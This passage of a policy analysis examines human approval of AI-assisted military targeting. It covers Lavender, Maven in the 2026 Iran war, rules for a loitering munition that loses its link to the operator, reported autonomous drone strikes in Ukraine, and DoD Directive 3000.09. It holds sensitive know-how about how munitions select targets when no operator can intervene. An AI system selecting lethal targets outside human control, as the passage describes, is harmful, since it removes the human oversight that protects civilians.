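*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) may explain part of the disagreement. Nine of the 13 studies it reviewed found automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker when experts performed tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. A targeting officer is an expert with a strong reason to be careful, but one who has to clear 60 proposals an hour is also under pressure to work quickly, as those workers are.

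Long shifts bring further problems. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve a system's requests stop paying close attention to them. Their examples come from general AI agents, such as coding assistants. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms and automatic cues did not improve detection. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to notice fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses.

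These experiments support giving approvers independent evidence, and asking them for their own assessment before showing them the match. They do not establish a single rate at which soldiers defer to machines.

### Errors people make without a machine's advice

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right or is not involved. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

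In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009, when his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos writes that he "still got it wrong" even with air support, radio communications and elite soldiers.

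Ramos had several apparently independent sources and the authority to refuse. Their agreement did not make them right, and people who expect an enemy on a ridge may all misread the same movement. He accepts that software flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to decide. His argument is about close combat on the ground, where intentions are hard to read, and he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. By that reasoning, an isolated air-defence radar would be a better candidate for autonomous attack than a command post in a village.

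Human error is a good reason to give people better tools and to have others check their work. It justifies removing the person only if the machine does better under the same conditions, and the public figures do not show that it does. Tech Brew reports that, as of 2024, Maven, the Pentagon's targeting AI, correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in US military tests, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts. The software has improved since, but the tests involved tasks such as telling a truck from a tree, which is easier than deciding whether the truck is a lawful target.

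### Lavender

The debate over brief approvals is mainly about Lavender, an Israeli program. The NZ Herald reports that it gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, so the army can quickly produce many potential human targets. An officer who receives such a score faces much the same problem as one who receives a match for a signal, although Lavender does not search for transmitters.

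Press reports in 2024 said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers sometimes took about 20 seconds to approve a target. At that speed, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 working hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each. This calculation does not measure how often officers made such short checks.

The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said army rules required analysts to examine each target independently. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* similarly states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, although it lists automation bias among the challenges. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds are probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level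 of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

The public evidence does not establish how long officers usually spent or what else they looked at. RUSI, a British defence think tank, also urges caution about claims for Israel's targeting software because little information is available. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of the score at which a person could become a target. Lowering that score adds many names at once, with weaker evidence for each. This choice resembles advance authorisation because it covers a category of people before anyone has considered the individuals in it.

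Software of this kind also increases the number of possible attacks. Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff who said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and Shereshevsky argues that armies have often shown restraint partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software can remove that limit. Even if an officer checks each strike perfectly, the total destruction may be far greater than before, and an officer who sees one proposal at a time cannot easily judge that total.

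### Maven and the war against Iran

The United States uses Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to video and other data that its analysts had no time to examine. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the platform combines many sources on one map, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.

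Computer-vision software draws a box around a possible target on the user's screen. The user can select it, compare available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and then watch the result. Analysts are still responsible for checking the AI's labels. Language models from Anthropic have helped users search and summarise the data. Anthropic has been in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

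In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But its figures cover speed and staffing, and don't show whether the smaller team noticed as many mistakes. Some of its information also comes from Palantir's own documents.

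The United States and Israel began a large campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

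A rate of 1,000 strikes a day is one every 86 seconds. Checking each strike for five minutes would take about 83 hours of work a day, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking each for an hour would take 125 people. The pace alone therefore does not prove that approval was superficial, particularly as planners may have studied many of the first day's targets long before the war. Whether it was superficial depends on how many people had the authority to refuse and what each of them saw. A team of 20 on eight-hour shifts would have less than ten minutes of staff time to find and check each target and choose the weapon.

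Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials told O'Connor much the same. Cooper and the critics may both be right, since a person can make the final decision without having time to test it.

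Outsiders cannot yet tell how well the approvals worked. Early in the war, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear how, and how much, US forces were using Maven and other AI tools in Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, Al-Monitor reports. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. An ongoing US investigation has found the United States responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Media reports say the building had once been part of a military complex. These accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or what the approver knew about it.

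More is known about an earlier strike, in 2019. While US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, connects these accounts.

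If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it, which a commander in the middle of a raid had little time to find out. Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. This is weak evidence about the software, because the military has not disclosed which strikes Maven assisted.

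### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The US test for an autonomous weapon is whether it can select and engage targets by itself. In its paper on defining autonomy, CSIS argues that people still apply this test mainly to drones and munitions. It proposes applying the test to software as well, whether the software runs inside a munition or on a computer that commands one.

The proposal would close a gap in weapons review. When a program picks the target and orders a simple missile to fly to the coordinates, a review of the missile alone would miss the choice of target. Under the CSIS definition, the program would need the same review as a Harpy.

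The definition would not cover software that only proposes targets. Lavender, as the army describes it, and Maven, as CSIS describes it, both leave the order to a person. Sharma, in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, cites scholars who classify the Gospel, another Israeli targeting program, as decision support for commanders and not as a weapon. That classification reasonably describes who gives the order, but it does not show that the person has checked anything. An approver with 20 seconds per target could keep a program outside the definition without providing much of a safeguard.

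CSIS also suggests a much wider test, under which the directive would apply to any military software agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That might cover Maven, but also programs that plan routes or allocate ammunition. Senior officials would not have time to review every update to all of them carefully.

The word "can" creates a further difficulty because an approval step may be only a setting that an administrator could switch off. Applying the Pentagon's rule for two-mode munitions to software would be consistent, and would stop a force from avoiding senior review by promising to leave the approval step on.

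The narrower CSIS definition is therefore worth adopting for software that issues strike orders itself. Software that proposes targets needs different rules on how many proposals each approver receives, what evidence accompanies them, and how often approvers catch planted errors. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo similarly urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons to the legal and operational risks of decision support. CSIS wants the United States to develop military autonomy faster, so its proposal is meant to bring targeting software under review and accountability, not to keep it out of use.

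## What happens when the link to the operator fails

A person can approve or veto a strike only with a working link to the weapon. Attacks on communications put that link at particular risk. Armies often protect their headquarters and radio sites with jammers, which drown out other signals, and an attacker that jams the enemy's radios may also disrupt its own. Distance, hills and the curve of the earth can also break a link. CSIS calls this dependence on an operator the "one critical weakness" that today's unmanned systems share.

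The link can also endanger the operator. Whenever the operator's station transmits, the enemy can search for the source, as Russia's Rubicon does when it hunts Ukrainian drone crews. A crew may therefore choose not to transmit even when nobody is jamming the link.

When the link fails, the aircraft flies on without contact and needs a rule for what to do next. People decide on that rule before launch, but an enemy with a jammer can largely determine when it takes effect.

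### Four rules for a lost link

Suppose a loitering munition is looking for a brigade's antenna, an operator must approve any strike, and the link fails. The designers or the commander could have chosen any of four rules for this case.

| Rule | Human decision that remains | Military value lost | Error that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the mission | The decision to launch | The attack, and often the munition | The munition comes down on people or property |
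| Wait for the link to return | Strike approval, if contact resumes | Time, in which the target may leave | The operator approves in a hurry, from an outdated picture |
| Continue only against an approved target | Strike approval, but no veto | Any target that nobody had yet approved | The munition follows the wrong object, or hits people who arrived after the approval |
| Choose a new target | Advance authorisation, if a commander gave one | Little | The munition attacks something that nobody has assessed |

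Abandoning the mission is usually the safest rule for people near the target, but it gives the defender a cheap way to protect a headquarters, because a working jammer would turn back every munition.

Waiting for the link to return only postpones the choice between striking and abandoning the attack, because the munition will eventually run out of fuel or power. The operator keeps the decision if the munition has orders to abandon the attack after waiting ten minutes, but not if it has orders to then strike anything that fits the target profile.

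If a weapon continues against an approved target after the link fails, it may be unclear whether the target is still the one the operator approved. This is fairly clear if a camera has kept one vehicle in view since the operator chose it. It is less clear when the weapon homes on emissions, because a matching signal that starts up after the antenna falls silent may come from another transmitter. A cautious force would treat the approval as ended when the target's signal stops. It could also set a time limit, since an approval that is still sound after ten seconds may be out of date after 20 minutes.

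A munition that is allowed to choose a new target when the link fails becomes a weapon that selects targets without an operator. A commander who expected an operator to check every target may not have studied the whole area, and the enemy can prevent those checks by jamming the link. Allowing the munition to choose a new target is therefore defensible only where the commander could lawfully have launched it without a link.

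In an invented example, 40 of 100 munitions lose contact with the operator, 30 before the operator has approved a target and 10 afterwards. Each munition that goes on to attack makes one strike. As in earlier examples, 4 percent of approved strikes are wrong, compared with 29 percent of unchecked strikes. If the munitions wait, half of the lost links return.

| Rule | Strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
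| Abandon | 60 | 2.4 |
| Continue if a target is approved, otherwise abandon | 70 | 2.8 |
| Wait, then abandon | 80 | 3.2 |
| Continue if a target is approved, otherwise wait, then abandon | 85 | 3.4 |
| Continue if a target is approved, otherwise choose a new one | 100 | 11.5 |

Combining the cautious rules recovers 25 of the 40 strikes that jamming would otherwise prevent, all on targets that a person approved. Compared with this, letting the munitions choose new targets immediately adds about seven correct strikes and eight wrong ones. If they waited and chose new targets only if contact did not return, they would add about 11 correct strikes and four wrong ones. The result depends heavily on location. In a desert where nearly all the emitters are military radars and only 2 percent of matches are wrong, choosing new targets would add less than one wrong strike.

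### Three kinds of automation

News reports use "AI drone" for weapons that differ widely in which decisions they leave to people. Some only guide themselves in the last seconds toward a target that a person chose. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. Its operator locks on to a target, and the software then follows that object in the camera image without recognising what it is. The attack continues even if the link to the operator fails. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025.

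Other systems recognise possible targets automatically but leave a person to confirm them. In the Lancet attacks that CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station, where operators help choose the target before the Lancet strikes. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

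One weapon can combine these functions, and outsiders find them hard to tell apart. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Russian reporting presented one Lancet strike as a sign of improved AI, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the weapon to the end.

When the machine selects the object to attack, no person picks it out or confirms it beforehand. The main reported cases from Ukraine are the V2U, the test near Bakhmut and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. None of the reports describes a weapon that homed in on transmissions, so they are evidence about attacks without an operator but not about emission homing.

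### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that first appeared in combat in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) draws mainly on two Ukrainian sources. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate says the drone can search for and select targets by itself. Serhii Beskrestnov, an expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, said Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May 2025.

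Beskrestnov also reported that seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk that month, apparently after detecting vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. If the drones did choose civilian targets, Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to distinguish them from military ones, or that developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them.

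It is also possible that a person chose the targets. Operators could fly early V2Us over a mobile network, and CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had the necessary modem, but those recovered in October and November did not. CSIS nevertheless treats the May attack as one in which the drones departed from a planned mission and selected targets autonomously.

The evidence that the drones select their own targets is stronger for the later ones, because nobody could have steered them in flight. But the lack of a link does not prove that a drone selects targets, since one that flies to fixed coordinates does not need a link either. Other evidence comes from Ukrainian examinations of the onboard computer and software, and from how the drones behaved. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

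In its paper on defining autonomy, CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though the V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if end-to-end autonomy requires more than full autonomy does, such as planning a route and deciding how to strike. A V2U that selects and attacks targets by itself would be an autonomous weapon under the US directive even without those abilities.

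### The test near Bakhmut

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a New Scientist report of 10 June 2026 that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones in combat two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* summarises the interview. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a mode that gave operators no connection or video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

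People still made some decisions in this account. Smith notes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the drones searched inside a defined area, so somebody had set its limits. Setting those limits was advance authorisation with a very broad target profile.

The only public evidence is one supplier's account. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that the drone maker was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a person only at the last step. Even if the later inspection was accurate, finding bodies would not show how the drones had selected their targets, or whether any of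 the soldiers were already wounded or trying to surrender.

One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. That is a guess, because Ukraine could have had legal or diplomatic reasons for not repeating the test. Ukraine also may not have given up the idea. At the same press event, other officials indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

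### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had used an experimental AI system to choose its final target. The report, summarised by Meduza, cites Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others.

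The investigators said the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its computer was not encrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain and code indicating what kinds of objects it would attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had directed the drone to that petrol station, where its software was reportedly meant to find propane tanks. The drone failed to get past a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

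Journalists could check only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computing modules in the wreckage, but the evidence about what the software did comes from the Ukrainian side.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called a Molniya drone's strike on a petrol station the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Headlines went further, such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). According to the investigators, however, people chose the petrol station and the type of object to attack, and the software only had to pick out a tank there. Other drones in the Molniya family follow a target their operator has locked, so the model name does not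 show what role a person played.

It is uncertain whether an operator would have prevented the deaths. A pilot with a video link might have steered around the building or broken off the attack. But the reported failure was in navigation, not target recognition, and an explosion among propane tanks might have killed more people. Petrol stations are also normally civilian, and the reports do not say that soldiers were using this one. If none were, the attack was unlawful once people chose the station, whatever the software did later.

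The public evidence does not show a weapon in any of these three cases losing its link and then starting to choose its own targets. The later V2Us and the Zaporizhzhia drones had no link, and the drones near Bakhmut reportedly cut theirs as part of the test. The people who built or launched these weapons had decided beforehand to do without an operator.

### The argument from jamming and speed

Many supporters of autonomous weapons consider such decisions unavoidable. A Canadian drone expert quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* calls autonomy "the inevitable pathway drone warfare will follow". CSIS argues for autonomy on the grounds that most remotely controlled systems become useless when they lose their link and need a lot of people. In Ukraine, it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. CSIS also argues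 that Russia learns from every engagement, so a country that keeps deliberating falls behind. CSIS wants the United States to start experimenting now, in training and exercises.

Speed is a separate argument for autonomy, because a person may not have time to assess a radar that transmits for only a few seconds. A Small Wars Journal article predicts that commanders will press to remove the human, which they may come to see as a practical necessity before anyone has formally approved it. It recommends that the Pentagon specify when forces may do so, because the US directive does not make clear how much human judgment is appropriate under jamming. It also warns that if both sides automate their responses, fighting could escalate before leaders have time to stop it.

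A weapon that may be jammed needs some way to finish an attack without contact with its operator, but the mass-produced Molniya drone already does this with a target its operator has chosen. According to Meduza, this was the only way either side had used machine vision at scale in attacks before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Jamming alone has therefore not made it necessary for the machine to select targets. The case for machine selection is stronger when the link fails before any target comes into view, which is likely if the jamming starts far from the targeted headquarters. The argument that human selection is too slow applies mainly to brief radar signals, and hardly at all to communications masts.

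### Alternatives to selection by the machine

The first alternative is a more resilient link. An operator who only approves strikes does not have to fly the aircraft, so occasional contact may be enough. But the operator still needs a recent picture of the target, and a short notification that the software has found a match cannot replace it. Every radio link can be jammed, and any transmission from the operator's side may help the enemy find the crew.

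A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone avoids both problems because the control link sends out no radio signal. The operator can watch and stop the attack until impact. But according to CSIS, the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight. The cable suits a short attack on a known command post better than a search lasting several hours. It can also break, so the drone still needs a rule for what to do when the link is lost.

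If a munition must fly without contact, planners can narrow its mission, for example to one site that staff have just studied, with a flight short enough that their information is still good. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that decisions made before launch are enough. Once a drone is jammed, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites that attack and the Bakhmut test in support of a treaty, and thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

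A narrow mission only partly answers this objection, because it does not recover what the drone saw. Investigators can still compare the place and time of impact with the commander's written order. If the order covered one antenna for ten minutes, a strike on a school two kilometres away is plainly outside it. The same strike may fall within an order that covered every transmitter in a district until dark, and the commander can more easily say that nobody could have foreseen it.

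The remaining alternative is to forgo some attacks, but a headquarters that survives can go on directing artillery fire. Losing an attack matters less when the target is fixed, because a force that has confirmed the target's position can use a weapon that flies to set coordinates and needs no link. It matters most for mobile radars, which may move before anyone can arrange another attack. In the invented example, a force that combines the cautious rules gives up 15 of 100 strikes, about four of which would have hit the wrong object.

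## National rules for approving autonomous weapons

Commanders can decide how widely a munition searches, or what it does when its link fails, only within limits that designers and officials set years earlier. The most detailed public rules for that earlier stage are in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy, not law, so the department can waive parts of it or replace it without a vote in Congress.

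### The 2012 directive and the 2023 revision

The department issued the first version in November 2012, partly to let work on autonomy go ahead. That summer the Defense Science Board had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive introduced the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a senior review for weapons that select their own targets.

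*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 revision of the DoD directive as the first major update. Scharre had led the group that drafted the original. The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to support the reviewers. Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that these additions turned a vague process into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch agreed that little had changed, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

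The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost their communications link, for example because of jamming. The 2023 version omits this explicit prohibition. The practical difference is probably small, because a munition built to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and so needs the senior review anyway. But designers now have to work out from the definitions what they must prevent.

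### Two approvals

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

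| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and doctrine show that they can |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish its attack within the limits its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
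| Objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using it account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | The tests assess performance under realistic conditions, and show that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Later changes | No separate item | A monitoring system can detect changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

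Under the time-and-area requirement, a munition that nobody can contact after launch has to stop by itself once its time expires or it leaves its area.

The directive does not require the department to publish its decisions. Human Rights Watch noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. That might mean the process discouraged proposals, the exemptions covered most projects, or the department kept its reviews secret.

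### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only objects;
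- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some jammers.

These weapons still go through testing, legal review and the department's ordinary purchasing process.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the two senior approvals and the checks attached to them. The separate sections on testing and legal review contain no waiver, so an official would need other authority to skip those steps. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. During a war, a commander who wanted a searching munition could probably argue that the need was too urgent for almost any delay.

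### Testing

The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. Its definition of failure covers jamming, decoys, lost communications, coding errors and human mistakes, so testing a weapon only when everything works as planned would not be enough. The department wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but the directive gives no figure for those levels. The department does not ask for the lowest possible risk, and notes that a weapon could achieve that by never attacking anything.

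Testers need many trials to show that a weapon rarely makes a particular error. If the weapon makes the error in a fraction *p* of attacks, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 - *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be at most 0.05. This requires *n* to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 - *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. They therefore need about 300 trials without an error to show a rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1 percent.

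Simulation, which the directive encourages, makes such numbers feasible. But a simulated valley, like a test range, contains only the emitters that someone thought to include.

### Three weapons under the directive

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A homing missile that a pilot fires at a known radar | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A loitering munition sent to search a valley for any matching emitter | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
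| A loitering munition that cannot attack until an operator approves the target | Semi-autonomous, if it has no autonomous mode | No |

The missile is semi-autonomous even though nobody controls it in flight. The Department of Defense includes "fire and forget" munitions in this category if their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target. A pilot who fires at a radar transmitting from a known direction normally meets that condition.

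The searching munition fails this test because the commander has selected a type of radar rather than a particular radar. Adding an operator with a veto would move the munition into the operator-supervised subclass, but would exempt it only if its task was one of the two kinds of defence on the list.

The third munition may use the same receiver and matching software as the second. It is exempt from the senior review because software may find, identify and prioritise possible targets as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to attack. The directive calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, but sets no minimum time or evidence for an operator's approval of an attack. The research on automation bias therefore applies most directly to weapons that senior officials do not have to review.

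### Where the wording leaves doubt

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" do. A munition whose software could attack on its own, but whose makers have locked that function, arguably fits both definitions. The exemption depends on whether any mode is intended for autonomous use, which favours the manufacturer. The directive partly closes this gap by forbidding commanders, without specific approval, to modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

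It is also unclear when a homing missile becomes a searching weapon. The procedures for a fire-and-forget weapon must "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in view, but the text sets no minimum probability. A pilot might fire at a hillside where a radar was transmitting ten minutes ago, or where one has usually stood this month. The text does not say at what point the selected target becomes only a guess about what will be there.

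The term "specific target group" raises a similar difficulty. Just Security observes that the directive's examples all use the word "particular", which suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. It also notes that the department never says how narrowly a group must be defined. Three radars that staff have located and listed probably qualify. "The radars of the enemy's northern air-defence network" might qualify if someone has a complete list, but without one it looks more like a type of target.

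The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles may leave the most room for weapons that home on emissions. The exemption for crewed ships and bases covers only "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks, but the one for unmanned vehicles has neither limit. For example, a supervised munition could fly ahead of a group of drones and destroy the radars that could guide missiles against them. Officials could call this defending the drones, although it is also an ordinary attack on air defences. The exemption's wording does not rule out that argument, though its drafters probably had closer threats in mind and a strict reviewer could reject the argument.

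The directive permits US forces to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons after approval, but it does not list what officials have approved. Just Security's interpretation that US forces do not currently have authority to deploy such weapons therefore goes beyond the text.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered an updated directive within 90 days. The White House also ordered annual reviews of the directive and a classified annex to the memorandum to cover sensitive matters. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

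The deadline was 3 September. As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. Members of Congress could know more, because a law passed in 2023 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

NSPM-11 gives some idea of what the update should contain, though its aims can conflict. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a shorter review or more exemptions. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that with a munition that has no link after launch. If officials applied the definition strictly to each weapon in flight, it would weigh against approving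 weapons that search for targets as the Harpy does.

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). The questions covered friendly fire, civilian harm, what allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon group that develops such weapons had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. Gallego also raised the possibility that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Weapons that home in on emissions seem especially vulnerable to this, since they respond to signals that other people send.

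The department was revising its targeting doctrine in the same month. The doctrine guides how staffs choose and assess targets, while the directive governs which weapons they may have. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the revised text would give AI a more important role in target selection. The headline goes further and announces that the Pentagon "will entrust" the choice of targets to AI. A secondhand account from a site with Russian state funding is weak evidence for that claim, and AI could have a larger role while a person still approves every strike.

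### Congress, the auditors and a new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would have made the senior review a legal requirement. The draft also required that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation, that fail-safes allow manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would have created a repository for records of failures and near misses. The committee endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

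The supervision requirement would have gone beyond the directive. A Harpy that operators cannot contact after launch can pass a senior review under the 2023 text, but it would have been hard to reconcile with a statutory duty to allow intervention. The record of targeting logic would have helped investigators after a disputed strike if it survived the explosion or was transmitted beforehand.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill that was meant to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill did not explain what human judgment would look like. The bill listed what the machine must allow an operator to do, but not what the operator must know or consider first.

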